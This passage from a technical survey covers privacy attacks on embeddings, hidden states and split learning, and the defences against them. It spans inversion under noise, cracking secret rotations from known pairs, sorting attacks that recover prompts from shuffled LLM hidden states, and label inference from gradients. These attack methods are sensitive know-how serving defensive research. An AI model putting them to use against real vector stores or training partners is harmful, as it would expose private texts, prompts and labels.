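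On GTR-base, the first version of the denoiser raised the average similarity to the clean vector only from 0.918 to 0.932, but this made a large difference to the recovered text. The starting similarity is lower than the 0.96 in the worked example, as it would be if the vectors had a length of about 0.64 instead of 1. The same $\lambda$ can therefore disturb one model's embeddings more than another's.

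Stronger noise added little protection within the range that Wang and colleagues tested on GTR-base. The word score (F1) in the table combines the share of reconstructed words that are correct with the share of original words recovered.

| $\lambda$ | BLEU | Word score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 49.3 | 78.2% |
| 0.008 | 49.3 | 78.1% |
| 0.010 | 48.8 | 77.2% |
| 0.012 | 48.1 | 77.3% |
| 0.015 | 46.3 | 75.8% |
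| 0.018 | 43.8 | 74.2% |
| 0.020 | 39.7 | 72.0% |

They trained the attack only for $\lambda = 0.01$, so an attacker who trained it for stronger noise might do better at 0.02. They did not measure how well search works at these noise levels. There may be a useful setting between 0.02 and 0.1, the level at which search breaks down, but these experiments do not show one.

The attack also worked on kinds of text missing from its training data. It scored 48.7 on medical exam questions, compared with 66.9 without noise. On news articles, which were longer, it scored only 7.9, but Vec2Text scored only 10.2 on the clean vectors. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the attack recovered names or whole texts exactly. Many real attackers would have an easier task. If the owner uses a public embedding model and adds the noise afterwards, the attacker can query the model directly and train a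 denoiser on clean examples.

### What a formal guarantee promises

Differential privacy can limit what any attacker, even one with a denoiser, learns from a single embedding. The version for this purpose is local differential privacy, in which each person adds noise before sharing anything. Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, define it with the same factor as in private training, but applied to single texts: no output may be more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely for one text as for any other. The rule covers every pair of texts, including a relevant and an irrelevant search result, so a strong setting such as $\varepsilon = 1$ makes search much less accurate. Suppose a search finds a relevant document 90% of the time and misses it 10% of the time. It can miss an irrelevant document at most 2.7 times as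 often, or 27% of the time, so it must return each irrelevant document at least 73% of the time, whatever kind of noise is used.

Most defences for embeddings therefore use a weaker guarantee, metric local differential privacy, which replaces $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the two texts' embeddings. The positive and negative notes from the earlier example are 0.14 apart, so at $\varepsilon = 10$ their probabilities of producing any given noisy embedding can differ by a factor of at most about 4. An attacker who initially thought the two notes equally likely can become at most 80% sure which is correct. For two unrelated texts with embeddings at right angles, the factor can be as large as about 1.4 million. This guarantee can protect a detail while leaving the topic exposed, which suits search better.

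Even this guarantee can require very large amounts of noise. The usual method, the generalised Laplace mechanism, draws noise $z$ with a probability density proportional to $e^{-\varepsilon \lVert z \rVert}$. The noise has an average length of $d/\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, so at $\varepsilon = 10$ it would be about 77 times as long as a 768-entry embedding of length 1. Search could not work with such vectors. Tsai and colleagues nevertheless report useful embeddings at $\varepsilon = 10$, so their experiments presumably scaled the vectors or the noise differently. Their values of $\varepsilon$ can be used to compare the strength of their settings, but not to judge how much protection a vector of length 1 would get.

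### More selective defences

Three newer defences try to change only the parts of an embedding that an attacker needs. SPARSE, from Tsai and colleagues, adds more noise to the entries most closely linked to a chosen kind of information, such as diseases. TextCrafter (Tang, Jiang and Niu, 2025) learns how to perturb each embedding. *Mitigating Privacy Risks in LLM Embeddings from Embedding Inversion* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes Eguard, a network that converts each embedding into a new one meant to contain less information about the text. SST-2, in the table, is a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative.

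| Defence | Test | Attacker's success without and with the defence | Utility without and with the defence | Adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARSE ($\varepsilon = 10$) | Search among Quora questions | 89.3% and 33.7% of sensitive words recovered | Search score of 0.840 and 0.822 | Retrained on protected vectors, but without a denoiser |
| TextCrafter | SST-2 | 83% and 0% of texts recovered exactly | Accuracy of 98.5% and 79.0% | None |
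| Eguard (T5 embeddings) | SST-2 | Word score of 93.9% and 4.8% | Accuracy of 94.3% and 93.8% | Retrained on protected vectors; trained to reverse the defence |

SPARSE finds the sensitive entries of an embedding by comparing sentences that contain the chosen words with copies of the same sentences without those words. It trains a classifier to tell the two apart using as few entries as possible, and gives each entry $i$ a weight $m_i$. The noise in that entry is proportional to $\sqrt{m_i}$, so an entry with four times the weight gets twice the noise.

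The gain over ordinary Laplace noise was modest on STS12, a test of how well embeddings reflect human ratings of sentence similarity. Without a defence, Vec2Text recovered 60.1% of sensitive words, and the embeddings scored 74.3% on STS12.

| $\varepsilon$ | Words recovered, Laplace noise | Words recovered, SPARSE | Task score, Laplace noise | Task score, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3% | 34.1% |
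| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7% | 65.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0% | 74.2% |

SPARSE's advantage was much larger on the Quora questions, where Laplace noise at $\varepsilon = 10$ left 57.4% of sensitive words exposed. But on STS14, another similarity test, SPARSE left slightly more words exposed than Laplace noise did when $\varepsilon$ was 20 or higher.

Tests with Vec2Text may also understate the leak. At $\varepsilon = 10$ on STS12, a simple network that only predicts which words are present recovered 29.6% of the sensitive words from SPARSE's vectors, while Vec2Text recovered 19.3%. Removing a sensitive word also doesn't always hide the information it conveys. In one example, Tsai and colleagues count the defence as successful because the reconstruction omits the word "coronary", but the reconstruction still mentions a heart attack and heart disease.

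The formal guarantee also means little for information that the weights have missed, because SPARSE measures the distance between texts by magnifying differences in entries that receive little noise. An entry with a weight of zero keeps a noise weight of only one millionth, which multiplies distances along it by 1,000. Two texts that differ by 0.1 in that entry alone would count as 100 apart, and at $\varepsilon = 10$ the guarantee would allow their probabilities of producing the same output to differ by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

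Deleting the sensitive words before computing the embedding is a strong alternative to adding noise. On FIQA, a set of financial questions, deletion gave a search score of 0.212. SPARSE at $\varepsilon = 10$ scored 0.235 but still exposed 31.6% of the sensitive words. Tsai and colleagues assumed that deletion exposes none of them, though the surrounding words might sometimes reveal what is missing.

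TextCrafter uses reinforcement learning to train a network that proposes a disturbance for each embedding. The reward is higher if a classifier finds no personal information in the disturbed embedding and if that embedding lies near the centre of a group of embeddings. A second network chooses a direction $v$, and TextCrafter removes the part of the disturbance along $v$ before scaling the rest to a fixed length. The embedding's component along $v$ therefore stays the same. Tang and colleagues sometimes describe $v$ as the sensitive direction, but if it were, the defence would leave the sensitive information unchanged.

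With a disturbance of length 2.5, TextCrafter kept accuracy between 74.5% and 79% on four classification datasets. Gaussian noise at $\lambda = 0.1$, which has a similar length, kept it between 63% and 73%, while undefended embeddings reached 86% to 98.5%. Accuracy overstates the result on ADE, a dataset about the side effects of drugs, where TextCrafter's accuracy was 75% but its F1 score, averaged equally over the classes, was only 51%. Tang and colleagues tested the defence only against Vec2Text and did not train an attacker on the disturbed vectors.

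Eguard aims to reduce mutual information, which measures how much an embedding $e'$ reduces uncertainty about the text $x$:

$$I(x; e') = H(x) - H(x \mid e')$$

$H$ is uncertainty in bits. If four texts are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. An embedding that narrows them down to two leaves 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Real texts are too varied for a direct calculation, so Eguard uses a second network to compress each text into a vector and estimates how much information the two vectors share. It trains the converting network to reduce this amount while preserving performance on chosen tasks. (The published formulas have the signs the wrong way round, but the text makes the aim clear.)

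Eguard has the best reported results of the three and was tested against the strongest attackers. Liu, Yao and colleagues gave one attacker the defence so that it could produce protected embeddings for training, but the attacker's word score was only about 6%. Another attacker trained a network to turn protected embeddings back into the originals and recovered less than 8% of the words. The defence worked less well on embedding models it had not been trained on, so an owner who changes models would probably need to retrain it.

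Summaries that a decoder wrote from Eguard's protected T5 embeddings scored 38.3% for overlap with reference summaries, almost as high as the 39.6% for summaries from the original embeddings. The standard inversion attack had a word score of only 3.6% on the same dataset. A summary usually shares many words with its source, and can reveal a diagnosis without repeating the original sentence. An attacker who trained the same kind of decoder could therefore learn much more from a stolen embedding than the inversion score suggests.

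## Can embeddings be encrypted and still be searched or used?

Unlike noise, ordinary encryption hides an embedding completely from anyone without the key. If a company encrypts its disks with a standard cipher such as AES, someone who steals a disk learns nothing from it. But a search system ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's, and AES turns two nearly identical vectors into unrelated strings of bits. The server therefore has to decrypt the vectors before searching them, and an intruder or an employee of the hosting company can then read them in memory.

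AES still works well for vectors that nobody needs to search. Some vector databases keep a deleted vector's numbers in storage and only mark them as deleted. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) proposes encrypting such vectors with a key that the system later destroys. Once the key was destroyed, an inversion attack recovered nothing.

### Secret rotations

One way to keep search working is to rotate every vector in the same secret way before uploading it. A rotation is a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$, and it leaves all dot products unchanged:

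$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a^\top Q^\top Q\, b = a \cdot b$$

For example, a 90-degree rotation changes the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), but their dot product is still 0.8. If the owner rotates the stored embeddings and each query in the same way, the server returns the same documents as before, but an inversion attack trained on ordinary embeddings mostly fails.

An attacker who knows the texts behind some of the stored vectors can work out the rotation from these pairs, much as ALGEN uses pairs to translate between two models. If the columns of $E$ are the embeddings of those texts and the columns of $Y$ are the matching stored vectors, then $Y = QE$ and

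$$Q = Y E^{-1}.$$

In the example, the two pairs give four equations for the four entries of $Q$. For embeddings with 768 entries, an attacker needs about 768 independent pairs to solve for $Q$. They might get these pairs by submitting documents for the company to index, if they can tell which vector belongs to which document.

*SHARD* (Kurilenko, 2026) tested this attack on a system that had cut each embedding to half its dimensions before rotating it. The attacker could recover the rotation with about as many known pairs as there were remaining dimensions. The attacker then identified the right paragraph 99.8% of the time, using a reference collection that overlapped with the private texts.

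Some systems control access by giving each department of a company its own secret rotation, so a query from the personnel department matches only personnel files. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) found that such methods kept the departments' search results apart, but that a few hundred known pairs of original and rotated embeddings let an attacker recover another department's embeddings. With more pairs, the attacker could also construct queries that worked on files they had no right to search. The tests assumed that the attacker got the pairs by colluding with the hosting company, so they measure what protection remains after a partial leak.

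Kurilenko tried to limit the damage by sorting the vectors into groups and giving each group its own rotation. If an attacker has 1,000 known pairs spread over 100 groups, only about ten help with any one group. Hiding a group's rotation lowered an inversion attack's word score from 66.5% to 24.2%. But the method leaves the first few dimensions unrotated so that the server can find the right group, and when that part was wide, eight known pairs restored much of the attack's lost score. Changing the rotations after a breach did not prevent the old and new copies from being linked, because the unrotated part and the lengths of the rotated parts stayed the same. Each was enough to match at least 99.96% of the records present in both copies.

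An attacker who finds the rotation matrix on the server can reverse the rotation without any pairs. *Ghost Vectors* reports that rotation cut the overlap between reconstructed and original texts to 0.073 on a scale from 0 to 1. After the attacker copied the matrix from the server's configuration and reversed the rotation, the overlap rose to 0.215, about the same as for unrotated vectors (0.207).

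Multiplying every vector by a secret number is even weaker. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* points out that the attacker can undo the scaling by dividing each vector by its length.

### What distances reveal on their own

Distances can give away the vectors even if the owner uses a more complicated transformation than a rotation. Suppose it preserves dot products exactly, and the attacker knows the original $e_1$ behind one stored vector $y_1$. For any other stored vector $y$, the unknown original $e$ must satisfy

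$$e_1 \cdot e = y_1 \cdot y.$$

The attacker can calculate the right-hand side, so each known vector gives one linear equation in the entries of $e$. With as many independent equations as $e$ has entries, the attacker can solve for $e$ exactly. Revealing only distances instead of dot products does not help, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance between $a$ and $b$ is $2 - 2\,a\cdot b$.

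Even without any known pairs, the distances show which documents are near-duplicates and how the collection divides into groups. Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues (2026) note in *A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* that a server operator who guesses the embedding model can compare these groups with public texts to label them by topic.

Distance-comparison-preserving encryption preserves distances only approximately. The SAP scheme multiplies each vector by a secret factor and adds a small amount of random noise, whose size the owner sets with a parameter $\beta$. Kermarrec and colleagues measured recall on 8.8 million web passages, as the share of a query's ten true nearest neighbours that the search returned. Recall was 0.93 without the noise, 0.82 at $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.70 at $\beta = 1$.

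Searching with SAP is as fast as searching without protection, but its noise protects queries less well over time because a server that receives many queries about the same subject can average much of the noise away. Kermarrec and colleagues expect SAP to hinder embedding inversion, but they did not run an inversion attack. A proper test would use an attacker who removes noise before inverting the vectors. Nouyep and colleagues found in experiments that this kind of encryption, too, could reveal which department a vector belonged to.

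### Storing questions instead of documents

*Shadow Queries* instead leaves the document's embedding out of the database. A language model writes ten questions or search phrases that the document would answer, and the owner stores the embeddings of these in random order. If a user's query is close to one of the stored embeddings, a separate list links that embedding to its document.

The researchers tested the method on ten search datasets, with documents cut to 32 tokens. The average search score fell by only 0.016, and on two datasets it rose. Vec2Text's average word-overlap score against the original documents fell from 0.91 to 0.27, while ordinary noise lowered it to 0.40. An attacker who knew the method looked for the ten vectors belonging to one document, reconstructed the questions and asked the same language model to piece the document together. The overlap score then averaged 0.34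 and reached 0.45 on the worst dataset.

These scores probably understate the leak, because they compare the attacker's text with the document rather than the stored question. A perfectly reconstructed question such as "Anna Weber HIV test result" would score poorly against a long medical note but still reveal something private. Depending on the dataset, a document's ten questions together contained between 48% and 80% of its words. The adaptive attacker also had to guess which vectors belonged together, which someone who had also stolen the list would not need to do.

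### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate a dot product without seeing the numbers. A toy version shows how. The client chooses a secret number, 7. To encrypt 5, the client picks a random number, say 12, and sends the pair (12, 12 × 7 + 5), which is (12, 89). To encrypt 2, the client picks 9 and sends (9, 65). The server wants the dot product of this encrypted query, (5, 2), with a document vector (3, 4). It multiplies the first pair by 3 and the second by 4 and adds them:

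$$3 \cdot (12, 89) + 4 \cdot (9, 65) = (72, 527)$$

The client subtracts 72 × 7 from 527 and gets 23, which is 3 × 5 + 4 × 2. The server has handled only the disguised numbers.

This toy is easy to break, since anyone who knows one encrypted number can calculate the secret. Real schemes use long secret vectors and add a small random error to every ciphertext, and no one knows an efficient way to recover a secret from such noisy equations. CKKS, a common scheme for this purpose, gives slightly inexact results because of the errors. In Kurilenko's tests, no score was off by more than about two millionths, and the top result never changed. CKKS can also pack many numbers into one ciphertext, so one operation handles many documents.

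*GoldenRetriever* (2026) encrypts the query with CKKS but stores the document embeddings unencrypted, so the server can read them, as in the toy example. Multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. This design protects a patient who searches a public medical library, but not a hospital whose database of patient records is stolen.

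Kermarrec and colleagues compared four schemes on one server with the same 8.8 million passages. EMVP and BNTM encrypt both the stored vectors and the query. Tiptoe encrypts the query and also hides which part of the collection it concerns. The table gives speeds at a recall of 0.9 for every scheme except Tiptoe. Tiptoe's recall never exceeded 0.28, and its figures are estimates from a smaller test.

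| Scheme | Queries per second | One-time transfer | Data sent per query | Memory read per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 48.7 | – | 3 KB | 0.64 GB |
| SAP | 53.4 | 54 GB | 6 KB | 0.64 GB |
| EMVP | 12.0 | 91 GB | 126 MB | 2.15 GB |
| BNTM | 1.1 | 72 GB | 1.6 MB | 1.69 GB |
| Tiptoe | 0.02 | 151 MB | About 61 MB | 0.15 GB |

EMVP is only four times slower than an unprotected search, so Kermarrec and colleagues reject the belief that encrypted search is impractical. But they ran the client and the server on the same machine, so their timings exclude network delay. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, EMVP's 126 MB answer would take about ten seconds to arrive. The answer is so large because the server cannot read the scores to pick the best ones, so it has to return data for every vector it checked. After about 215 queries, the client would have received 27 GB, the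 size of the whole unencrypted collection. An owner with enough disk space might do better to store the vectors locally and search them there.

BNTM sends far less data than EMVP, but the client must do more work to decode each answer. BNTM also lets the client check that the server computed the answer correctly, though this check made each query take 1.4 times as long in a smaller test. EMVP rests on a newer, less studied mathematical assumption than BNTM, but Kermarrec and colleagues could not certify the exact security level of their BNTM settings. Both schemes still reveal to the server which of about 3,000 clusters of similar passages each query concerns.

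Tiptoe hides which cluster is being searched by making the server process the entire collection for every query. Its low recall comes partly from searching only one cluster and partly from rounding the vectors to a few bits. The benchmark also switched off two features that Tiptoe's developers use to improve recall. Kermarrec and colleagues rank Tiptoe as the most private of the four, but it keeps only the query private. Its underlying retrieval method multiplies the encrypted query by a database that the server can read, so Tiptoe would not protect stolen vectors.

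Graphics processors can make encrypted queries practical on much larger collections. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU*, Isozaki, Bratina and Kim (2026) searched a billion vectors in about six seconds per encrypted query and found the labelled answer among the top ten 90% of the time. A faster version took 1.8 seconds and found it 78% of the time. Both versions shorten the vectors and check only a small set of candidates. The times exclude decryption and network transfer.

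Secure multiparty computation splits the work among several parties instead. An owner can split the document vector (0.8, 0.6) into (5.1, −2.3) and (−4.3, 2.9), which add up to it, and give one part to each of two servers. Each server computes the dot product of its part with the query (0.6, 0.8). The results, 1.22 and −0.26, add up to the correct dot product, 0.96. If the owner chose the first part at random from a large enough range, neither server can learn the document vector alone, but together they can recover it by adding their parts. To hide the query as well, the servers must exchange masked values, which adds traffic.

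### Trusted hardware

Some processors, including Intel chips with SGX, can run a program in an enclave, a protected area of memory that the operating system and the machine's owner cannot read. The owner of the vectors first gets a signed statement from the chip identifying the program in the enclave, then sends the enclave the decryption key. The program searches the unencrypted vectors inside the enclave, so the search is as accurate as one outside it and, according to Kermarrec and colleagues, almost as fast.

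The owner must then trust the chip's manufacturer instead of a mathematical assumption. Enclaves also have a history of side-channel attacks, in which an outsider infers secrets from timing or memory access patterns. In a vector search, the access pattern could reveal which cluster a query concerns, much as with EMVP and BNTM. Kermarrec and colleagues knew of no published enclave-based vector search with measurements comparable to theirs.

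### Storing a face without its embedding

Face login is easier than search because the system only has to decide whether a new picture matches one stored record. Encrypting the record with a key kept on the same device would not help if a thief got everything stored there. Websites avoid this problem by storing a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password but not feasible to reverse. But two pictures of the same face never give exactly the same embedding, and even the smallest difference changes the hash completely.

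A fuzzy extractor corrects small differences between embeddings before hashing. Suppose an embedding is a single number, 23, and the allowed reference points are the multiples of ten. An earlier scheme called Facial-FE stores a hash of 23 and the offset from 23 to the nearest reference point, −3. At the next login, the embedding is 21. The system adds the offset to get 18, rounds to 20, and subtracts the offset to recover 23, so the hash matches.

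The offset is the weak point because it reveals that the number ends in 3. Over hundreds of entries, such details reveal a lot about a face. In an attack called PIPE, Prabhakar and colleagues trained an image generator on the offsets. Depending on the version of Facial-FE and the dataset, the underlying recognition model accepted between 61% and nearly 100% of the generated faces as the right person. One version picks its reference point at random, which had kept three older attacks below 6%, but PIPE still succeeded more than 61% of the time. Another scheme, based on noisy equations, failed when the same picture was registered twice, because the two records gave the attacker enough equations to recover the embedding exactly for all 1,000 pictures tested.

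Their own scheme, Snapper-FE, stores no offset. It rounds first and hashes the result. For example, 23 and 21 both round to 20 and match, while 26 rounds to 30 and does not. The full scheme divides the embedding into 21 blocks, hashes each one separately and accepts a face if at least four blocks match. PIPE's success rate against it fell to between 0.4% and 1.1%, no better than guessing.

| CelebA photographs | Unprotected embedding | Snapper-FE |
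|---|---|---|
| Right person accepted | 91.1% | 83.5% |
| Wrong person accepted | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Generated faces accepted by the recognition model | 100% | 0.4% |

A check takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Taking several pictures at login and using the majority result raised correct acceptances above 92% and cut false acceptances below 2%.

The scheme is better at hiding what a face looks like than at preventing access to the account. A thief with the stored record can test public photographs against it offline. If each photograph has a 4% chance of matching, the chance that at least one of 100 matches is about 98%. The security proof also assumes that each block is hard to guess. By its formula, keeping the error per block at one in a million requires about 70 bits of unpredictability, equivalent to 70 coin tosses. Prabhakar and colleagues have not measured how much real faces provide.

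### Hidden states in outsourced language models

Someone who rents a server to run an open language model may want to keep the prompt secret from its operator. Secure multiparty computation can do this, but existing methods are thousands of times slower than ordinary use, according to *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025). The non-linear steps are the slowest part, and replacing them with simpler formulas makes the answers worse.

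Three proposals, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, save time by showing a party hidden states whose entries are in a secret random order. PermLLM also shuffles the tokens. The designers argued that nobody could try every order, since even 100 entries can be arranged in about $10^{158}$ ways.

The attacker doesn't need to try every permutation, because sorting the values gives the same list however they were shuffled. For example, (0.3, −1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −1.2) both become (−1.2, 0.3, 0.8). Like SIPIT, the attack recovers the prompt one token at a time, but it compares each candidate's sorted hidden state with all the sorted vectors received. This works even when the tokens are out of order, because only one vector depends on the first token alone. The attacker accepts near matches, since the same calculation gives slightly different results on different machines.

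With both kinds of shuffling, the attack perfectly recovered at least 97.6% of 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B, and at least 99.0% in Gemma 2 2B. STIP and Centaur also hide the table that turns tokens into vectors from the server, but many models reuse that table in their last layer, which the server has in shuffled form.

The STIP and Centaur papers give a mathematical argument that a shuffled hidden state reveals less than a projection of the input onto a single number. Thomas and colleagues reply that even one number can be enough to identify a token, provided each candidate token produces a different number.

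Noise and depth do not reliably solve the problem. *Hidden No More* (2025), the published version of the work, found that the attack also remained effective against several noise-based defences. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested four practical defences against hidden-state inversion, and none prevented it completely.

*Hidden No More* proposes a replacement called Cascade, which divides a prompt's tokens among several parties. A party that lacks the earlier tokens cannot easily test candidate tokens one at a time. Cascade withstood the paper's own attack and earlier ones with moderate overhead, but parties that pooled their hidden states could run the original attack again.

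### Encrypted hidden states in joint training

Homomorphic encryption can also protect the hidden states that a client sends to the server in split learning. The client encrypts them, and the server applies its layers without decrypting them. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) list this among the main defences in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* and warn that it adds computation and traffic. This overhead recurs with every batch of training examples, whereas a search system encrypts its stored vectors once.

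Training also creates a leak that search does not have. Suppose the server's first layer multiplies the hidden state $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, and $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output. The gradient for the weights is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \delta z^\top.$$

If $z$ is (2, 1) and $\delta$ is (0.1, −0.3), the rows of this matrix are (0.2, 0.1) and (−0.6, −0.3), which are both multiples of $z$. A client who decrypts a single example's gradient so that the server can update its weights therefore reveals the direction of the hidden state. The parties have to keep this gradient encrypted, or at least add up the gradients of many examples before decrypting. Encrypting only the hidden states also does not hide labels that other readable gradients expose.

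The table compares the protections when they work as intended and the attacker does not have the key.

| Protection | What can still leak | Loss of accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk encryption | Everything in a running server's memory | None | Small |
| Secret rotation | All distances; the vectors themselves, given enough known pairs | None | Small |
| SAP | Approximate distances; clusters searched | Recall falls from 0.93 to 0.82 or 0.70 | Almost no loss of speed |
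| Shadow queries | The stored questions and their subjects | Search score falls by 0.016 on average | Ten vectors per document, written by a language model |
| Encrypted query only | All stored vectors | Almost none with CKKS; large with Tiptoe | Seconds per query for a billion vectors on one GPU |
| Encrypted query and vectors (EMVP, BNTM) | Clusters searched | Almost none | 4 to 45 times slower, plus 1.6 to 126 MB per query |
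| Trusted hardware | Side channels, such as memory access patterns | None | Close to normal speed; trust in the manufacturer |
| Snapper-FE (face login only) | Whether a guessed face matches | Correct acceptances fall from 91.1% to 83.5% | 0.9 milliseconds per login |
| Shuffled hidden states | Nearly every prompt, word for word | None | Far below full multiparty computation |
| Multiparty computation for language models | Everything, if the parties collude | Some, from simplified formulas | Thousands of times slower |

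## Can one party in joint training infer another's private labels?

Encrypting hidden states protects the party that sends them. In split learning, the party with the labels faces a separate risk, because the gradients it sends back depend on those labels and could reveal them. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an online platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what its users watch, but only the company knows who buys the product.

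To predict purchases, the two companies match their records of the same people, then train one network together. The platform runs the first layers and the advertiser runs the rest. Because the records are matched, the platform knows which user each returned gradient belongs to. In the U-shaped arrangement that Shabbir and colleagues describe, a client keeps both the first and last layers, so the server running the middle layers is the party that might infer labels.

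### What the gradient reveals

Let $\ell$ be the logit for a purchase, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ the predicted probability, and $y$ the label, which is 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The gradient of the loss $L$ at the logit is again the predicted probability minus the correct one:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \ell} = p - y$$

The platform sees this number only through the gradient it receives at the cut, $g = (p-y)\,v$, where the vector $v$ measures how the logit changes with each entry of the hidden state.

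Suppose 1% of users buy, and the network predicts about 0.01 for everyone. The factor $p-y$ is then −0.99 for a buyer and 0.01 for a non-buyer. Since $v$ has a similar length for both groups, a buyer's gradient is about 99 times as long as a non-buyer's. Li and colleagues tested this on Criteo, a dataset of responses to online advertisements. They measured the leak AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen buyer's gradient is longer than a randomly chosen non-buyer's. It was consistently above 0.9 in the first 500 training steps.

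The direction of a gradient also reveals the label, even if all the gradients have the same length. If $v$ is (1, 2) for a buyer and (2, 1) for a non-buyer, their gradients are (−0.99, −1.98) and (0.02, 0.01), which point in nearly opposite directions. In the networks Li and colleagues examined, the vectors $v$ for different users always formed acute angles with each other, so the sign of $p-y$ split the gradients into two groups. The platform can assume that the smaller group contains the buyers. When they gave the attacker one known buyer's gradient for comparison, the leak AUC on Criteo was 1.

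In some systems, the label holder has no layers and only adds up the logits that each party computes. Each example's gradient then has one negative entry, at the correct class. Fu, Zhang and colleagues used this to recover every training label in six datasets (*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*, 2022).

### Completing the network

The platform can also infer labels after training, without any gradients. Fu and colleagues call this model completion:

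1. The attacker keeps the layers it trained with the label holder.
2. It adds a few new layers with random weights, which will turn its hidden states into predicted labels.
3. It trains the combined network on a few records with known labels and many without, using the network's own predictions as provisional labels for the latter.
4. It applies the result to any record whose features it has, including people who were not in the training data.

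Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy the known labels from its own employees. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the attacker had the left half of each picture. With 40 known labels, it inferred 80.2% of the training labels. The same method starting with untrained layers reached only 17.0%, so most of the success came from the joint training.

A party can infer labels more accurately by interfering with training. It enlarges the updates to its own layers when successive updates point the same way, and reduces them when they reverse direction. Its hidden states become useful sooner, and the label holder's layers come to rely on them. This raised the attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.2% to 84.8% and lowered the joint model's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, a drop the label holder might not notice.

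More participants make the attack harder. On images of breast tissue, the active attack's F1 score stayed above 0.70 with up to eight participants and fell to 0.64 with ten. It rose to 0.76 when the attacker added two features that other participants also held.

### Attacks that need fewer known labels

*Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022) extended the direction attack to any number of classes. The attacker scales all gradients to the same length and starts one group around a known example of each class. It then assigns every gradient to the nearest group, moves each group's centre to the average of its members, and repeats these two steps. After training, when gradients are no longer available, the attacker can group hidden states instead. On CIFAR-10, this identified 99.7% of training labels but only 72.3% of labels for new pictures.

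*ExPLoit* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2021) treats the labels and the other party's layers as unknowns to solve for. The attacker starts with random labels and a substitute network, replays the training, and adjusts both until the gradients match those it received. The attacker also favours definite labels that occur in the expected proportions and that the substitute network can predict. Matching gradients alone, as in the earlier UnSplit attack, was no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 when the label holder had several layers. ExPLoit needs the class proportions but no individual labels. However, the reported accuracy assumes the attacker can tell which group of records belongs to which class.

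*LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for known labels or class proportions. The attacker sorts its own records into groups, tries different ways of assigning labels to the groups, and trains a model for one round under each assignment. It chooses the assignment whose gradient is most similar to the real gradient. On a set of tumour records, the correct assignment had a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the wrong one −0.72. Ten classes have 3,628,800 possible assignments, but testing classes in pairs reduces the number of trial models to 190. When the label holder has its own layers, the method also needs their initial weights to have a known sign, and the researchers made them all positive.

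The table shows the share of labels inferred correctly for training records, except for LEA, where the figures are for validation records. Where ExPLoit or clustering has two results, the first is for the cut nearer the output.

| Dataset | Attack | Known labels | Labels inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LEA, with layers on both sides | None | 82.8% |
| MNIST | ExPLoit | None | 99.7% |
| MNIST | Gradient clustering | 10 | 100%; 99.9% |
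| CIFAR-10 | Model completion | 10 | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model completion | 40 | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Model completion | 320 | 85.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ExPLoit | None | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient clustering | 10 | 100%; 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Model completion | 400 | 62.7%, counting the top five guesses |
| CIFAR-100 | ExPLoit | None | 94.4%; 65.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient clustering | 100 | 100%; 22.1% |
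| Yahoo Answers | Model completion | 100 | 63.4% |
| Criteo | Model completion | 100 | 68.3% |

The rows are not a fair ranking of the attacks. Fu and colleagues gave the attacker half of each picture, whereas Kariyappa and Qureshi gave it the whole picture. ExPLoit's accuracy also rose with training, from 30.7% on CIFAR-100 after one pass through the data to 94.4% after ten. LEA scored between 81% and 94% on a credit dataset where always guessing the more common label would be right about 91% of the time.

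### Why does label inference work?

Most of these tests used pictures, which an attacker could often label by looking at them, whereas nobody can tell from a user's viewing history whether that user made a purchase. Liu, Xu and colleagues argued in *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (March 2026) that attacks on trained layers succeed largely because labels in such datasets match natural groups in the inputs. In their account, the attacker's layers mainly extract features, and the label holder's layers learn which features go with which label.

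Liu, Xu and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels on five image datasets. The highest value in the label holder's layers was 13 to 307 times the highest in the attacker's. The gap grew as more parties shared the features, which they call "model compensation".

Their mathematical proof is less convincing because it treats the labels as something the last layer produces. Real labels exist before the network processes anything, and processing a vector cannot add information about them. Combining several parties' vectors can, but otherwise deeper layers can only make existing information easier to use.

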